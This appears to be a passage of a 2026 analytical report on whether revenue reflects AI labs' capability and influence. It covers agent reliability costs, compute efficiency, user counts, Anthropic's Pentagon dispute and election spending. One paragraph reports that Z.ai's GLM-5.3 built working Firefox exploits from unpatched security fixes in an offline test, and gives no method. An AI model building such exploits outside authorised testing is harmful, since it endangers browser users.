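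A small difference in reliability can produce a large difference in sales. Suppose one agent completes each step of a ten-step job correctly 99% of the time, and a cheaper one 95% of the time. The first finishes the job without an error about 90% of the time, and the second about 60%. If each job takes 500,000 output tokens, the first would cost $25 at Fable's price and the second $7.50 at Kimi K3's. The success rates are invented, but the prices are from Gordon (2026), *China’s Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs*.

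| Cost of fixing a failed job | Average total cost with the reliable agent | Average total cost with the cheap agent |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $35 | $48 |
| $10 | $26 | $12 |

A buyer for whom mistakes are costly would choose the reliable agent even at more than three times the price, while other buyers would choose the cheaper one. Mistakes cost little in most corporate work, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, which quotes an investor who expects open models to eventually handle 95% of businesses' queries. Even then, the leading labs would receive over 70% of the revenue if they handled the other 5% and charged 50 times as much per query.

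### Z.ai's small sales

Z.ai had revenue of $106 million in 2025, about a fortieth of Anthropic's. Yet in July 2026 investors at times valued Z.ai at more than 1 trillion Hong Kong dollars ($127.6 billion), so they plainly did not treat its revenue as a measure of its technology. However, its shares fell 40% in two days after Moonshot released Kimi K3.

Its GLM-5.3 model is more capable in some areas than those sales suggest. In an offline test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked out the weaknesses from security fixes that had not yet reached users. A regulator who watched only companies with large revenues would have missed this capability.

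But Z.ai still trails the frontier labs in general capability. GLM-5.3 scored 32 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 58 for Opus 5.5 and 36 for Anthropic's small Haiku 5.5. Mantell and Stewart reported that when Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, the open-weight ones struggled even with well-defined coding and data analysis. Z.ai's low revenue was a reasonable sign that it was weak at general office work, but it was a poor guide to how well Z.ai could attack software.

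### Use that brings in little or no money

Google's models are as strong as anyone's by some measures, but a ranking by published revenue would leave them out. Usage is a rough substitute. Rijo reported that developers were sending nearly 32 billion tokens a minute through Google's interface in October 2026, 40% more than three months earlier. That is about 17,000 trillion tokens a year, which would be worth $17 billion at a hypothetical average price of $1 per million tokens, or about $4 billion at 25 cents. Other benefits have no price. Kanchwala, in *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*, relayed Pichai's statement that questions in Google's AI Mode are about three times as long as ordinary searches, which suggests that people trust it with harder questions.

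A lab earns nothing directly from a model it keeps to itself. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported that the model took first place while only selected users could try it. It could hardly have affected Google's sales by then. The coding agents that OpenAI's researchers use also appear in its accounts only as a cost. If these agents speed up research, the lab may be gaining capability fastest where it records no revenue.

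The large majority of ChatGPT users pay nothing, so OpenAI's revenue hardly reflects the many questions they ask. Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product, told Big Technology in November that people make about a fifth as many search-like queries on ChatGPT as on Google.

A price cut can make revenue fall while use rises. If a lab halves its price and customers use 60% more tokens, its revenue drops by 20%. Someone who saw only the accounts might conclude that the model had become less useful, even though customers were doing more with it. This matters in AI because prices are falling quickly. Stewart (2026), summarising Epoch AI research in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of performance is falling faster than for any earlier transformative technology. A lab has to keep improving its models or greatly increase their use just to keep its revenue steady.

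### Doing more with the same compute

Using compute instead of revenue to measure capability would miss differences in labs' algorithmic efficiency, which is the amount of capability a lab gets from each unit of compute. Algorithmic efficiency improves when researchers find better training methods, cleaner data or designs that need fewer calculations. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that it was rising about sixfold a year, so a training run that needed 600 units of compute one year would need about 100 the next.

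A rough way to combine the two is to multiply them:

effective compute = compute × algorithmic efficiency

Suppose one lab trains a model with 10 units of compute and an efficiency of 1, while a rival has 4 units and an efficiency of 3. The rival's effective compute is 12, so it would probably have the better model. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, the rival's threefold advantage in efficiency equals about seven months of progress. That advantage disappears if the larger lab learns the same methods, because the comparison then depends on compute alone.

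Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. He works for Anthropic, which has less compute than its main rivals, so the claim is convenient for his employer, but Anthropic's lead on the ECI is consistent with the claim. He also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since labs use it to test new methods. A lab with little compute can therefore use efficient methods but may discover fewer of them.

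American limits on chip exports have forced the Chinese labs to economise. Meituan, best known for delivering food, said it trained its LongCat-2.0 model entirely on Chinese processors. Gordon reported in July 2026 that the model performed about as well as OpenAI's and Anthropic's releases from February. No one would have expected that from Meituan's revenue, which comes mostly from other businesses, or from its chips.

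### The case for revenue

Revenue is harder to game than a benchmark. A developer can train a model to do well on a known test, and Epoch AI acknowledges that its index overestimates models trained this way. Epoch has seen some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. A customer whose agent passes public tests but breaks the customer's software will stop paying for it. Labs can make their revenue look better by choosing favourable accounting or discounting heavily, but auditors check annual accounts, and revenue lasts only if customers keep spending.

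Revenue also reflects real use, which tests can miss. Hong tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two at the top of the ECI. An index score does not measure how much of a job a model will do. The amount thousands of companies spend on a model after trying it on their own work is better evidence of that.

Revenue can also reveal capability thresholds that don't stand out in an index. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined run rate grew 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized rate of 7.5-fold in the first eight months of 2026, while the long-run trend in the ECI was a steady 14 points a year. The same gain in points therefore came with much faster revenue growth in 2026, probably because coding agents had become reliable enough for businesses to give them whole tasks. There is no fixed rate for converting revenue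 into capability, but a sudden jump in revenue is a good reason to look for something that models have just become able to do.

Revenue helps pay for the compute behind the next models, so it may be more useful for forecasting capability a year or two ahead than for measuring it today. Investors' money and efficiency gains weaken this link.

Revenue is most useful for tracking one lab over time, when its accounting stays the same and its products stay similar, and least useful for comparing a lab that sells to programmers with one that gives a chatbot to a billion people or improves a search engine.

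### Measuring influence

Influence is the ability to change what other people, companies or governments do. A lab can have a lot of influence without much revenue, and vice versa.

The number of users shows how many people a lab's products reach. The labs' own counts are hard to compare because OpenAI reports weekly users and Google reports monthly ones. Sensor Tower, which applies one method to every app, estimated in May 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.1 billion monthly users, Gemini 662 million and Claude 245 million. Google's own figure for Gemini that month was 900 million. Reaching people is also different from persuading them, since someone who asks ChatGPT to convert miles to kilometres counts as a user even though OpenAI has hardly influenced them.

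Dependence is a better measure than revenue of a lab's power over a company or government. It depends on how long the customer would take to replace the lab and what it would lose in the meantime. If an insurer could switch models in a day, its supplier has little power over it, however large the bill. Open-weight models can spread widely without creating much dependence, because a company that has downloaded one can keep running it if the developer closes. Cursor, for example, built its Composer 2 coding model on Moonshot's Kimi.

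Dependence on a lab can also give power to others, such as the lab's home government. Gordon reported that American officials briefly cut off access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models for some users abroad and for foreign nationals. Customers in other countries learned that their access depended on the American government as well as on Anthropic. Z.ai, whose sales are a tiny fraction of Anthropic's, used the episode to promote models that governments can run on their own machines, a selling point that Anthropic could not easily match.

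A lab may influence technical standards without earning any money from doing so. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for AI models to connect to outside tools and data, and let anyone use it for free. OpenAI and Google later adopted it. A fair test of this kind of influence is whether competitors adopt a lab's design when they could have chosen their own.

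Political spending is easier to count than any of these, but it measures only the attempt to influence people. Judging the result requires comparing the policy a lab asked for with the policy governments adopted, and asking whether they would have adopted it anyway.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2025 the US Department of Defense gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic later sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk.

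The courts have split. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one. The Next Web reported that Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

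Anthropic's dispute with a customer suggests that revenue is a poor measure of influence. Anthropic was among the fastest-growing companies in history and passed OpenAI in sales during the year of the dispute, but it could not persuade the customer to accept two conditions.

Revenue probably helped Anthropic refuse the Pentagon's terms. The contract's full value was about a quarter of one per cent of Anthropic's October run rate, so the company could afford to lose it. A small lab that relied on military work might have had to give in. The designation could cost Anthropic more than losing the contract if other customers avoid Claude because of it, but the company's sales kept growing quickly in 2026.

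The case also complicates the use of dependence as a measure of influence. The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On that reasoning, the more the military relies on a lab, the stronger its grounds for removing the lab. Dependence gives a supplier power only while the customer can't replace it, and governments have unusual means of ensuring that they can replace their suppliers.

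### The November 2026 elections

AI companies and their investors spent heavily on the US congressional elections. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict state laws on AI, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million, about half a day's revenue at its run rate at the time, to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

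The news site Transformer concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and pro-safety ones did well. It also judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need President Trump's signature. The industry side started with several times as much money but seems to have got less of what it wanted, which is a good reason not to use political spending to measure influence.

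The result is weaker evidence on whether revenue brings influence. Anthropic, the lab with the most revenue, gave money to the more successful side, but its donation was tiny compared with its sales. Much of the industry groups' money came from investors rather than AI sales. Transformer also found that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Democrats won both houses by wide margins, so a group that had backed many Republicans would have done badly regardless of its spending or what it said about AI.

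A better test will come when the new Congress considers bills. If a lab asks for a specific clause and the clause survives opposition, that would be much stronger evidence of influence than the number of winning candidates the lab supported.

### Which figure answers which question

| Question | Best figure | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Which lab do customers pay the most? | Recognised revenue for the same quarter, on the same accounting basis | Google's AI sales are missing |
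| Is one lab's product becoming more useful? | Its revenue and its token use over time, together | A price cut can move them in opposite directions |
| Which lab has the strongest released model? | Two or more capability indexes from the same month, preferably with private tests | A lead of a few points may be noise and may not last |
| Which model should a company buy? | A trial on the company's own work, counting the cost of errors | The best model overall may be poor value for easy tasks |
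| Which lab might lead in a year or two? | R&D compute, its record of efficiency gains, and the money it can raise | Labs keep their best methods secret |
| Which models could cause serious harm? | Tests of the specific danger, including for open-weight models | A developer with small sales can have a dangerous model |
| Which lab reaches the most people? | Users as counted by one independent firm | Light and heavy users count the same |
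| Which lab has power over a company or government? | The time and cost of replacing it | The customer may be preparing to switch |
| Which lab shapes policy? | Laws and standards compared with what the lab asked for | Others may have wanted the same thing |
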